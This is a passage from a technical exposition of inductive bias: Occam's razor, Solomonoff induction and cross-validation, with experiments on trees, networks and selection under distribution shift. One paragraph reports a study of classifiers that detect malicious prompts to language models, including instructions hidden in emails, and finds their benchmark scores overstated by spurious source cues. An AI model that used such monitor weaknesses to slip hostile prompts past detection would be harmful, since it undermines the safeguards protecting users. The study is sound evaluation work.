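So the guarantee comes from having few rules with short codewords. At most 2^b rules can have codewords of b bits, so a class of simple rules is always small, but a small class can consist entirely of complicated rules. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, trace this point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental". They also give an example of a very flexible class with a simple formula. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, yet any number of points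 can be placed so that, whatever labels they are given, some α reproduces those labels.

People have often read more into such theorems than they prove. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that the original papers and an influential textbook could easily lead readers to think the mathematics justifies Occam's razor as a guide to truth. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also disputes that reading.

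### Webb's larger trees

If simple hypotheses tended to predict better, complicating a hypothesis without improving its fit should usually make its predictions worse. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested this on decision trees built by C4.5, a standard program of the time. C4.5 stops adding questions once its tree accounts adequately for the training data. Each leaf then covers some space that contains no training examples, and C4.5 gives that space the leaf's label too.

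Webb's program, C4.5X, can relabel regions that contain no training examples. Suppose C4.5 labels everything with A ≤ 5 positive because the three training examples there are positive. None of the three has B > 5, but five examples elsewhere do, and all five are negative. For the empty corner where A ≤ 5 and B > 5, C4.5X scores the evidence for each label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is how many of them have that label. The five examples with B > 5 give "negative" a score of 6/7, or 0.86, and the three with A ≤ 5 give "positive" a score of 4/5, or 0.80. C4.5X therefore adds a branch that labels the corner negative, without changing how the tree classifies any training example.

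Webb ran both programs on 13 data sets, mostly medical, randomly splitting each 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 produces a full tree and a pruned one, with some branches cut back, so there were 26 comparisons. The extra branches significantly raised accuracy in 15 of them and significantly lowered it in two. In most cases they increased the number of nodes by about 50%. The accuracy gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, and the tests somewhat overstate significance because the 100 splits reuse the same examples.

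The figures for one data set, on diabetes among Pima Indians, show how little the size of a tree reveals:

| Tree | Average nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full | 164.8 | 70.2% |
| full, with Webb's branches | 238.8 | 71.3% |
| pruned | 112.0 | 72.2% |
| pruned, with Webb's branches | 163.9 | 72.8% |

The full tree and the pruned tree with added branches are almost the same size, but their accuracy differs by 2.6 points. Both pruning, which shrinks the tree, and adding Webb's branches, which enlarges it, improved accuracy. Pruning can change the fit to the training data, so its success doesn't contradict Webb's result. The trees in Webb's experiment improved because of a different bias, the nearest-neighbour assumption that similar inputs share a label. There would be no such reason to expect complexity added at random to help. The method later became known as decision tree grafting, and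 Webb's web page, *Occams razor in machine learning*, points to a version in the Weka software package.

Earlier experiments that Webb reviews also gave mixed results. Murphy and Pazzani found that, on some artificial problems, the simplest trees consistent with the data predicted worse than slightly larger ones. Murphy later showed that a bias towards simple trees did well when the true concept was simple and badly when it was complicated. Holte found that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on a number of real data sets but never beat them.

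In 1999 Pedro Domingos reviewed the arguments and evidence for two versions of the razor. He agreed that we should prefer the simpler of two models that predict new data equally well, because people can understand it more easily. He rejected the claim that the simpler of two models with the same training error will probably predict new data better. He argued that this claim is false as a universal principle and unreliable as a rule of thumb, and that people who want to avoid overfitting would often do better to build in what they know about the problem.

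### Networks that fit random labels

Webb and Domingos were arguing about trees with a few hundred nodes at most. Deep networks posed a harder problem for the theory, because they seemed to generalise without drawing on a small class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. Networks trained with unchanged settings still learned to reproduce every label. They also fitted the training data when the labels were real but the pixels of each image were shuffled in a different random order. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. With the real labels, the same kinds of network fitted the training data and also did well on new images.

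Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment is evidence against the view that the class is small in practice because training can reach only a small part of what a network could represent. If the class were small, training error would be close to the error on new examples. With random labels, the error on new examples was 90%, but the training error was almost zero. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions, such as penalties on large weights. The networks did slightly worse on real images but still generalised.

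Noisy labels make the difficulty more general. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a rule that interpolates them has no training errors but gets at least 10% of equally noisy new examples wrong. The gap is therefore at least ten percentage points however much data there is, so no theorem can show that it is small. Statisticians had long treated a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign of trouble, and cases where it does little harm are called "benign interpolation".

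As a model gets larger, its error on new examples often falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern, called double descent, drew wide attention in 2019, although physicists and computer scientists had described it about thirty years before.

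### Low Kolmogorov complexity as an explanation

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this requires a new theory. A penalised polynomial of order 150, for example, can fit pure noise exactly, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve because the penalty favours simpler curves among those that fit. A larger model class can also give simpler results. If it contains the smaller class, its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple as the smaller class's, which is the usual intuition for the second descent.

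To say how a network with millions of weights could be simple, Wilson uses the Kolmogorov complexity K of the rule it computes, the length of the shortest program for it. No program can calculate K in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the rule sets an upper limit on it. With confidence 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. This is a relative of the Occam bound that also covers rules with some training errors. The number of weights doesn't appear in it. One can train a network by any method, compress it, and put the file size in place of K with a small correction. If the labels are random, a network that fits them can't compress far, so the bound is vacuous. If they are real, it may compress a great deal. Wilson cites a more refined bound of this family which shows, with at least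 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies no more than 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images.

A bound of this kind certifies a network after training. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) add two empirical claims to explain why training produces compressible networks that fit. They claim that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards rules with low Kolmogorov complexity. They support the claim about data by using trained networks to compress labels. On image collections and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the compressed labels took far less space than a plain list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

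In one test, Goldblum and colleagues fed tables of data to convolutional networks, which suit images because they apply the same small filters all over a picture. They turned each row of a table into an image with one feature per pixel. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, where neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. The networks still predicted well, and a bound based on their compressed size came close to their actual test error. They conclude that the networks succeeded mainly because of a general preference for simplicity. They report a similar preference in language models, even untrained ones with random weights.

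It isn't clear where the preference comes from. Wilson mainly suggests that simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights, and that their share grows with the size of the network. Experiments that drew weights at random until a network fitted the data give this some support. Those networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way, so the choice of optimiser may matter less here than it did for linear boundaries.

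### Is there a theorem about single models?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation appeals to the older theory, but the older theorems don't apply to it. Those theorems concern the simplicity of a class of rules, while the new explanation concerns the simplicity of the one rule that training returns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single rule to low error on new examples. Networks favour mathematical properties such as small weights or short programs, but calling such a property simplicity doesn't show that rules with it predict well.

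They anticipate the reply that such theorems exist. Bounds based on small weights or wide margins use the trained network to single out a class, so these bounds are also about classes, and they are usually vacuous for networks that interpolate. The compression bounds do apply to a single network, but they are tight only if some rule that fits the data is short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data.

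This seems right, but the compression bounds are still more useful than the objection might suggest. If a network fits its data and compresses well in a language chosen beforehand, that is enough to explain its low error on i.i.d. examples. But the bound doesn't explain why a short rule fitted photographs or airline delays in the first place, any more than it explained the fit of the 1,024 random rules.

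The bounds explain even less when a rule fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a rule that fits all m examples almost certainly takes at least 0.47m bits, whatever the code. The Occam bound on its error is then over 32%. But 1-NN also fits every example, and by Cover and Hart's formula its error on equally noisy new examples tends to at most 18%. A rule that fits noisy labels exactly can therefore have a much lower error than an Occam bound could guarantee.

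Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify the assumption that simple rules fit real data, and endorse none. One is to take it as a basic principle that the world is simple. They find this unhelpful, because if the success of machine learning is evidence that the world is simple, the world's simplicity can't also independently explain that success. Another is to look at how people make data sets, since collecting, sorting and standardising data may leave simple patterns for a machine to find. Webb similarly suggested in 1996 that people choose learning problems in which they expect the features to predict the label. This kind of explanation fits a curated set of photographs better than text gathered wholesale from the internet. A more modest approach is to give up on a general justification and defend the assumption separately for each kind of problem.

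### Solomonoff induction

A more ambitious answer is to build a learner that prefers short programs and prove that it does well on any data. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964. It is defined using a computer that can run any program, with each bit of the program chosen by a coin toss. A particular program of l bits has probability 2^(−l). The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it, and the learner predicts the next bit by comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations. If the sequence so far repeats 0001, a short program can print it and continue the pattern. A program that prints it and then breaks the pattern is usually longer, so it has less weight.

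The guarantee resembles the one for prequential codes. The learner's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all the programs give it, so it is at least 2^(−l) times the probability from any single program of l bits. Code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of probability, so the learner's total code length exceeds that program's by at most l bits. For a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits over the whole sequence, or 0.0001 bits per prediction after a million predictions. This holds for every sequence, without the i.i.d. assumption.

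However, a program's length depends on the language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, but for any given amount of data, someone can design a language that makes this constant as large as they like. For example, the straight line that fitted the three observations in arithmetic modulo 19 has a shorter program in Python than the cubic that fitted them too. But in a language with a one-bit instruction for the cubic, the cubic's program would be shorter, and Solomonoff's learner would initially favour it.

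### Simplicity relative to the information at hand

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute notion of simplicity will settle the matter, and they argue that experience can't settle it either. Whether a preference will work on the next problem is itself a question about an unseen case, so the no-free-lunch count applies to it. This undercuts the defence most people would give for preferring straight lines, which is that it has worked before. In the oatmeal example, there are 256 ways to label the eight kinds. If a taster has learned the complete labelling for each of a hundred kitchens, each of the 256 labellings is still equally common for the next kitchen among all the ways the series could continue. The hundred known kitchens are a reason to expect one labelling over another only if the taster already assumes that kitchens resemble each other.

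The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each with a built-in function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day brings a number x, and only the creatures whose function returns x when given x survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three numbers. If every possible function was equally common at first, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new numbers only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

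They give the same reply to Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that real data and networks seem to share a preference for low complexity, but ask what the complexity is relative to and why that preference should continue to work. Arguing from its success so far leads back to the same count.

Their own proposal measures a program's length relative to everything the learner can already look up, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a short command. Similarly, a learner with access to existing software can run an elaborate prediction method with a short program. Formally, Solomonoff's computer gets a second input that holds all this information, including interpreters for every available language. The original choice of language then matters little, because a short program can call up a better one.

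Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can beat this learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, up to a small constant, and that no short program can create such information. A predictor containing next year's sporting results would win easily, but nobody has a way to write one. Preferring the straight line to the cubic is therefore more than a matter of taste. It is easy to write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first observation, f(4) = 4, but a program that settles on that particular cubic so early would need the equivalent of the other two observations built in.

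The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the next kitchen is nothing like the others, the learner will do badly, and so will every other learner that lacks inside knowledge. The theorem's claim is weaker than "the world is simple", so it is much easier to defend.

### A predictor that no computer can run

But the learner would need unlimited computing time, and even then no program could calculate its predictions to a known accuracy. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that this rules out a universal method. The argument adapts one that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate this sequence, yet the predictor has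 a log loss of at least one bit at every step. A method that learns every computable pattern therefore can't be computable.

Solomonoff's learner escapes the argument because it isn't computable. One can approximate it ever more closely, but can never tell how far the current estimate is from the final value. Supporters call it a gold standard for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg replies that any approximation that runs on a real computer loses the property that made the standard attractive, its success on all computable patterns. It is also too easy to count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because any learning program can be made to qualify by choosing a suitable universal computer and time limit.

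Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. Solomonoff's learner succeeds in the long run because it gives every computable possibility some weight. Any other assignment of positive weights to the same possibilities would also succeed eventually, including one that gives long programs more weight than many short ones.

The proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues, which appeared six months later, partly answers this by giving a reason to choose one language over another, based on what the learner can reach. They acknowledge that computability remains an obstacle. They treat their learner as an ideal for unlimited computing power and describe the evidence that current AI systems resemble it as preliminary.

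For a system that has to run on a real computer, Sterkenburg recommends asking which bias it has and which data that bias suits. His example is a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of small networks with random weights. The networks tended to be more likely to compute a function the more a standard compression algorithm, Lempel-Ziv, could shorten its description. Mingard and colleagues compared this with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg reads it as a preference for what one particular algorithm compresses well, which leaves open what kinds of data would make that preference misleading.

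## Minimum cross-validation error: what predicted held-out examples will predict new ones

The most common way to find out which bias suits a set of data is to try several on it. In cross-validation, the user holds out some of the labelled examples, fits each candidate learner to the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-out examples. This method has a bias of its own. It assumes that whatever predicted the held-out examples will also predict new ones, and it can only choose from the candidates the user supplies.

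### The procedure and its assumptions

In K-fold cross-validation, K is the number of parts, or folds, usually 5 or 10.

1. List the candidates. They can be different learners or one learner with different settings, such as k-NN with several values of k.
2. Shuffle the examples and divide them into K folds of equal size.
3. Set the first fold aside, fit a candidate to the other K − 1 folds and record its errors on the first.
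4. Do the same with every other fold, so that each example is held out exactly once.
5. Average the errors over all the examples. This is the candidate's cross-validation error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every candidate, choose the one with the lowest error and refit it to all the data.

Leave-one-out is the extreme case in which every fold is a single example. With n examples, it normally takes n fits per candidate, but it needs no shuffling because there is only one way to make the folds.

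Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, attribute cross-validation's popularity to its generality, since splitting the data assumes only that they are i.i.d. This requires both that the order of the examples carries no information, so that any part of the data can stand in for any other, and that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Selection also assumes that at least one candidate is good, because cross-validation picks the candidate with the lowest estimated error even when all of them are bad.

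The order of the eight points does carry information, because their table lists the four negatives first. Without shuffling, two-fold cross-validation would train on the negatives and test on the positives, then do the reverse, and 1-NN would get all eight wrong.

### Three perfect scores on the eight points

The maximum-margin line, the one-feature cut and 1-NN all make zero errors on the eight points under leave-one-out cross-validation. 1-NN makes none because each point has the same label as its nearest neighbour. The cut x₁ = 1.5 makes none because two negatives have x₁ = 1 and two positives have x₁ = 2, so removing any one point does not change the gap between them.

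The maximum-margin line does move. Six of the eight refits give x₁ + x₂ = 2 again, but two don't:

- Without (1, 0), the line is 2x₁ + x₂ = 3. The left-out point has 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, so it is correctly labelled negative.
- Without (2, 1), the line is 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. The left-out point has 2x₁ + x₂ = 5, so it is correctly labelled positive.

| Learner | Leave-one-out errors | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
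| 1-NN | 0 of 8 | positive | positive | negative |
| maximum margin | 0 of 8 | positive | negative | positive |
| one-feature cut | 0 of 8 | negative | positive | negative |
| 7-NN | 8 of 8 | positive | positive | negative |

Cross-validation can't choose between the three learners with perfect scores, although no two of them agree on all of P, Q and R. One problem is the small sample. Even in eight independent tests, a learner with a true error rate of 30% would make no mistakes about 6% of the time. Another problem is where the held-out points lie. None of them is near R, for example, so the scores contain no evidence about which learner to trust there.

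The two refitted lines also label Q positive and R negative, while the line fitted to all eight points does the opposite. The refitted lines disagree with each other about P. A perfect cross-validation score therefore doesn't mean that the refitted lines agree with the final rule on other inputs.

The last row shows a different weakness. When one point is left out, only three of the other seven share its label, so a vote among all seven is always wrong. Yet with all eight points stored, 7-NN gives P, Q and R the same labels as 1-NN. It scores badly because leaving out a point unbalances the classes, which matters only because the sample is small and k is close to the sample size.

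### The dispute of 1996 to 1999

Cross-validation had a reputation for escaping the no-free-lunch theorems, because it seems to choose the bias from the data. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No free lunch for cross validation*, tried to show that it doesn't escape them in practice either. They estimate the average of a normal distribution from a sample, using either the sample's mean or its maximum. They hold out one extra draw, and cross-validation chooses the estimate closer to it.

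The mean is a much better estimator than the maximum, so sometimes picking the maximum can only do harm. With a sample of 16, the maximum is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above the true average. The extra draw is closer to the maximum than to the mean about one time in five.

Goutte (1997) replied in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* that proper leave-one-out, a stricter use of the method, gives the expected answer. Each of the 16 draws is held out in turn, and the other 15 supply the mean and the maximum. If the distribution has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is about 1.07 for the mean and 4.31 for the maximum. Leave-one-out picks the mean because this difference is large and there are 16 tests instead of one.

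Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, objected that any reasonable method would pass such an easy test. They tried a harder one, in which both candidates are right on average but one is needlessly large. They generated data from a constant plus random noise and used leave-one-out to choose between fitting a constant and fitting a sloped line. In a million simulated samples of each size, leave-one-out selected the line 19.7% of the time with 10 examples, 16.1% with 100 and 15.8% with 1,000. A standard statistical test set to a 5% risk of this mistake made it 5% of the time at every size, and Rivals and Personnaz concluded that such tests are preferable.

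### Where the 15.8% comes from

More data hardly help, for a reason that we can work out in four steps.

1. Least-squares fitting has a shortcut for leave-one-out. The error on a held-out example equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly that example pulls the fit towards itself. With p parameters and N examples, h averages p/N.
2. For large N, the leave-one-out score is therefore about the average squared training error multiplied by 1 + 2p/N.
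3. The line has one more parameter than the constant. It wins only if its slope lowers the total squared training error by more than about twice the variance of the noise.
4. If the true slope is zero, the reduction divided by the noise variance behaves like the square of a standard normal number. That square exceeds 2 with a probability of 15.7%, whatever N is.

The same threshold appears in Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which chooses the model with the highest value of

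log-probability of the data under the best fit − number of parameters.

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that leave-one-out cross-validation scored by log-probability approaches Akaike's information criterion (AIC) as the data grow, if the models being compared are true. The argument is heuristic in places, but simulations by Rivals and Personnaz agree closely with it. Ecologists use AIC heavily, and Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, warn them that using it to decide whether to add one variable amounts to a statistical test with a 15.7% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%.

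BIC, the formula from the theory of description length, penalises each parameter more heavily as the number of examples grows, whereas AIC's penalty per parameter stays the same. With 1,000 examples, BIC would add the needless slope less than 1% of the time.

Whether the extra slope matters depends on whether the user wants to predict well or to find the smallest true model. Arlot and Celisse call the first aim estimation and the second identification. The mistake does little harm to prediction. With 1,000 examples, wrongly choosing the line raises the expected squared error on new examples by about 0.4% of the noise variance.

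A stricter test more often leaves out an input that would improve predictions. If the true slope is twice its standard error, including the input improves predictions on average, but the 5% test keeps it only about 52% of the time, compared with about 72% for leave-one-out. So Rivals and Personnaz have a good case against using leave-one-out for identification, but a much weaker one against using it for prediction.

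*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) argues that people often care about identifying the true model, because they want to know whether an outcome depends on a certain feature at all. But Arlot and Celisse cite a 2005 proof by Yang that, in regression, no selection method can both identify the true model reliably and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error.

Whether cross-validation behaves more like AIC or BIC depends on the share of the data held out. *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020) explains that it behaves like BIC if that share approaches 100% as the data grow, and like AIC if each fold is a single example. Training on few examples handicaps large models, which need more data to fit well. The paper also notes that the usual choices between these extremes, such as a fixed number of folds or 30% for testing, are not the best for prediction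 as the data grow without bound, even in linear regression. The number of folds is therefore part of the inductive bias, although most users treat it as a technical setting.

### Choosing the worst score instead

Anti-cross-validation runs the same procedure but chooses the candidate with the highest error. Given the eight points and the table's four candidates, it would choose 7-NN. It performs as well as cross-validation on the no-free-lunch average, even though it sounds absurd.

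Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer with a guarantee for a simple version of the method, which trains m candidates on the first half of n i.i.d. examples and tests them on the second half. The expected risk of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate, as trained on the first half, by at most √(ln m / n). With 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.033 for three candidates, 0.083 for a thousand and 0.118 for a million. By the same argument, the expected risk of anti-cross-validation is within the same bound of the worst candidate's. The result extends to any fixed number of folds with a different constant, but leave-one-out is harder to analyse.

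The guarantee requires the i.i.d. assumption, which makes success on the second half evidence of later success, but it doesn't require good candidates or a simple true rule. If the source of the examples changes, the candidate with the worst record can turn out to be the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that trusting past success is itself a bias, which they call a "meta-bias" because it concerns the candidates' record and not the data directly.

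### What the score estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, show that cross-validation error is better understood as an estimate of the learning method's average error over all the training sets of that size that the source might have produced. People usually read it as an estimate of how often their final rule will be wrong. Plutowski, Sakata and White had earlier proved, in *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE*, that common versions of the procedure give unbiased estimates of an average of this kind.

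In ordinary linear regression with normal noise and fixed inputs, the cross-validation error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the training values, while the line's true error depends only on its coefficients. The residuals and coefficients are statistically independent, so the cross-validation error is no more likely to be high when a sample of labels produces an unusually bad line than when it produces a good one.

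This is a bigger problem for someone about to use one particular rule than for someone choosing between methods. Bates and colleagues cite earlier results showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in a sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either.

The usual margins of error are also too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which only four affected the label, and computed intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. They were too narrow because the standard formula treats the errors on different examples as independent, even though each example helps train the rules tested on the others. Bates and colleagues propose a nested version of cross-validation that estimates the variation more accurately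 but requires many more fits.

Searching through many candidates creates a further problem, because the lowest error can be due to luck. Rao, Fung and Rosales point out in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation* that faster computers and algorithms let people test thousands or millions of variants on the same data. Suppose that 1,000 candidates guess at random, independently of one another, on 100 yes-or-no labels. Each will average 50 mistakes, but the luckiest will make only about 34. Its error on new examples is still 50%. With just eight labels, about one random guesser in 256 gets them all right.

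The winner's score therefore overstates how well it will do on new examples, and more so when the list of candidates is longer. The usual remedy is to set some examples aside before the whole process begins and test only the winner on them. This corrects the reported error, but a candidate may still win by luck if the list is long and there are few data.

### Held-out examples against penalties for complexity

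Cross-validation and MDL can both decide how complicated a rule should be. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) compared them on an artificial problem in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label switches back and forth across 100 segments of equal width. Random noise then flips 20% of the training labels. A rule with about 100 switches can imitate the true pattern, but a rule with more can also fit the noise.

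For each d, a program found the rule with the lowest training error e on m examples. Three methods then chose d:

- Hold-out cross-validation trained on 90% of the examples and chose the d with the fewest errors on the other 10%.
- MDL minimised H(e) + H(d/m), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is roughly the number of bits per label needed to list the rule's errors, and the second is the number needed to state its switches.
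- A version of Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimisation minimised e + (d/m)(1 + √(1 + em/d)), which adds a penalty for the capacity of the class, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

MDL had the lowest error up to almost 1,000 examples, and the capacity penalty had the lowest between about 1,000 and 2,500. Above that, MDL, the capacity penalty and cross-validation all had similar error. Cross-validation was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the best method throughout and clearly beat each of the others at the sample sizes where that method did worst.

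MDL did badly in the middle range because it fitted the noise. Its formula shows why:

| Examples | 100 switches plus a list of errors | enough switches to fit every label |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.01 bits per label | 0.92 bits per label |
| 4,000 | 0.89 bits per label | 0.91 bits per label |

With 2,000 examples, describing the true pattern and its exceptions takes more bits than describing a rule with nearly 700 switches that fits every example. By 4,000 examples, the true pattern and its exceptions take fewer bits, and the rule MDL chooses drops abruptly to about 100 switches. With 40% noise, this drop had still not happened at 15,000 examples. Kearns and colleagues tried changing the weight of the penalties, but this only exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. However, they tested one simple two-part code, and a code that allocates bits differently could behave differently.

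They also proved that the difficulty goes beyond these two formulas. If a method chooses d from only the training error and d/m, and penalises increases in either, then for every sample size there are two problems such that the method does badly on at least one.

In the first problem, the true label is always negative, but noise flips some of the training labels. Allowing more switches steadily reduces the training error, even though the best rule has none (d = 0). In the second problem, each input is a string of bits, and the label says whether an odd number of the first m/2 bits are 1s. The rules may use only the first d bits, so training error stays close to one half until d reaches m/2, then falls to zero. A penalty small enough to allow a very complicated rule in the second problem also allows one that fits noise in the first. Cross-validation succeeds on both because it uses held-out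 examples to check whether the extra complexity helped.

The second problem also suggests how cross-validation can fail. To find the right rule, a learner needs roughly as many examples as there are relevant bits. If the number of relevant bits were 95% of the number of examples, holding out 10% of the examples would leave too few to find the rule. Kearns and colleagues prove that hold-out cross-validation does nearly as well as any other method would if it were given only the examples left for training, provided that the other method doesn't choose absurdly complicated rules. Holding out examples therefore does little harm when slightly less data makes little difference, but it can do a lot of harm when the learner improves suddenly near the full sample size.

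### When the source changes

All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured what happens when they don't, using classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Such a prompt might ask for help with a crime or hide instructions in an email that the model will read. The classifiers used the numbers that a language model computes internally while reading the prompt.

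Fomin combined 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a simple linear classifier had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fomin instead held out one whole data set at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

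The problem didn't show up on a conventional test set, which gave an AUC of 0.997 because its prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts. Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any sign of where a prompt came from, such as the layout of an email, was a spurious cue to its label. Another classifier identified a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time. The drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, and standard methods for discouraging the use of such cues didn't remove it.

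An inflated score doesn't by itself lead to a bad choice. If every candidate scored eight points lower on new inputs, the best one would still be the best. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, state that for selection, the candidates must rank in roughly the same order on the validation examples as on the new inputs.

Researchers trained 48 versions of a neural network on each of several biological tasks and compared the order of their errors on validation data with the order on data from new conditions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. On tasks that predict properties of molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the new molecules had unfamiliar structures. When the networks had to predict the effects of drugs they had not seen, it was 0.19.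 On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so choosing a network by validation error was about as good as choosing one at random.

In the second of these protein tasks, every new protein variant was fitter than the fittest one in the training data. The networks that extrapolated best were about four times as wide as those selected by validation, and their learning rates were about twice as high. The validation data came from the old fitness range and did not show that these settings would extrapolate better. The selected network's squared error was 11% higher than the best available network's.

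In the first protein task, the results favoured anti-cross-validation (choosing the model with the highest validation error) when collapsed networks were included. The correlations above leave out these networks, in which most units had stopped responding to the input. Including them made the correlation −0.75, because they did badly in validation but well on the new variants, where predicting the training average for everything was hard to beat. These networks had low squared error on the new variants but were useless for telling good variants from bad, so squared error can be a misleading measure of success.

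### Splitting by group or by date

Users who expect the source of their data to change can choose folds that imitate the change. A grouped split puts all the examples from one patient, hospital or data set either in the training folds or in the held-out fold. Fomin's second test uses a split of this kind.

How the examples are split into folds can strongly affect which learner is chosen. Suppose that 100 patients each supply ten almost identical scans, half of the patients are ill, and the scans contain no information about the illness. With random folds, 1-NN nearly always finds another scan of the same patient and copies its label, so its error is close to zero. With grouped folds, which keep all of a patient's scans together, its error is about 50%. Random folds are appropriate if the new scans will come from the same 100 patients, and grouped folds if they will come from other patients.

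Both cases use the same data and candidates, so the split alone changed which learner wins. A grouped split assumes that new groups differ from known groups about as much as known groups differ from one another, whereas a random split assumes that new examples resemble randomly chosen old ones. Grouping also leaves fewer independent tests. After Fomin merged two closely related data sets, the 105,000 prompts provided only 17 held-out groups.

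A time-ordered split trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones, then moves the dividing date forward and repeats. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* gives a practical reason to do this with weather forecasts. Leave-one-out would require a forecasting program to predict today's rain from data that include tomorrow's weather, which the program may be unable to do. If the examples are in date order, prequential coding also predicts each one using only earlier examples.

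Cross-validation that trains on earlier data and tests on later data assumes that the future will differ from the present about as much as the present differed from the past. It penalises learners that rely on short-lived patterns, even if those patterns hold in every random fold. It also favours learners that need little data, because the earliest rounds train on only a small part of the sample. No test can include a change that first occurs after the last recorded date.

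Similarly, someone who knew that the new protein variants would be fitter than any in the training data could hold out the fittest training variants and choose the network that predicted those best. Random folds would mix the fittest variants with the rest, so the cross-validation error would depend mostly on accuracy in the middle of the range.

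## Image classifiers that learn the simpler of two cues

If most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background and most photographs of land birds don't, a neural network could label most of them correctly from the background alone. The background is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, and a network that relies on it will probably mislabel a duck on a lawn. Whether the network uses the background or the bird depends on its inductive bias. k-NN users choose a metric and MDL users choose a code, but nobody writes down a network's bias, so researchers have to measure it.

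### Counting the functions of random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias of networks whose inputs are strings of seven bits. There are 2^7 = 128 such inputs and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, ways to label them with 0 or 1. The measurement has four steps:

1. Draw all the network's weights at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
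2. Feed in the 128 inputs in a fixed order and write down the 128 output bits. This string identifies the function that the network computes.
3. Calculate the string's complexity K with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low if the string keeps repeating earlier parts of itself.
4. Repeat this 100 million times and count how often each function appears.

Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose. These steps involve no training, so the preference must come from the network's structure and the distribution of its random weights.

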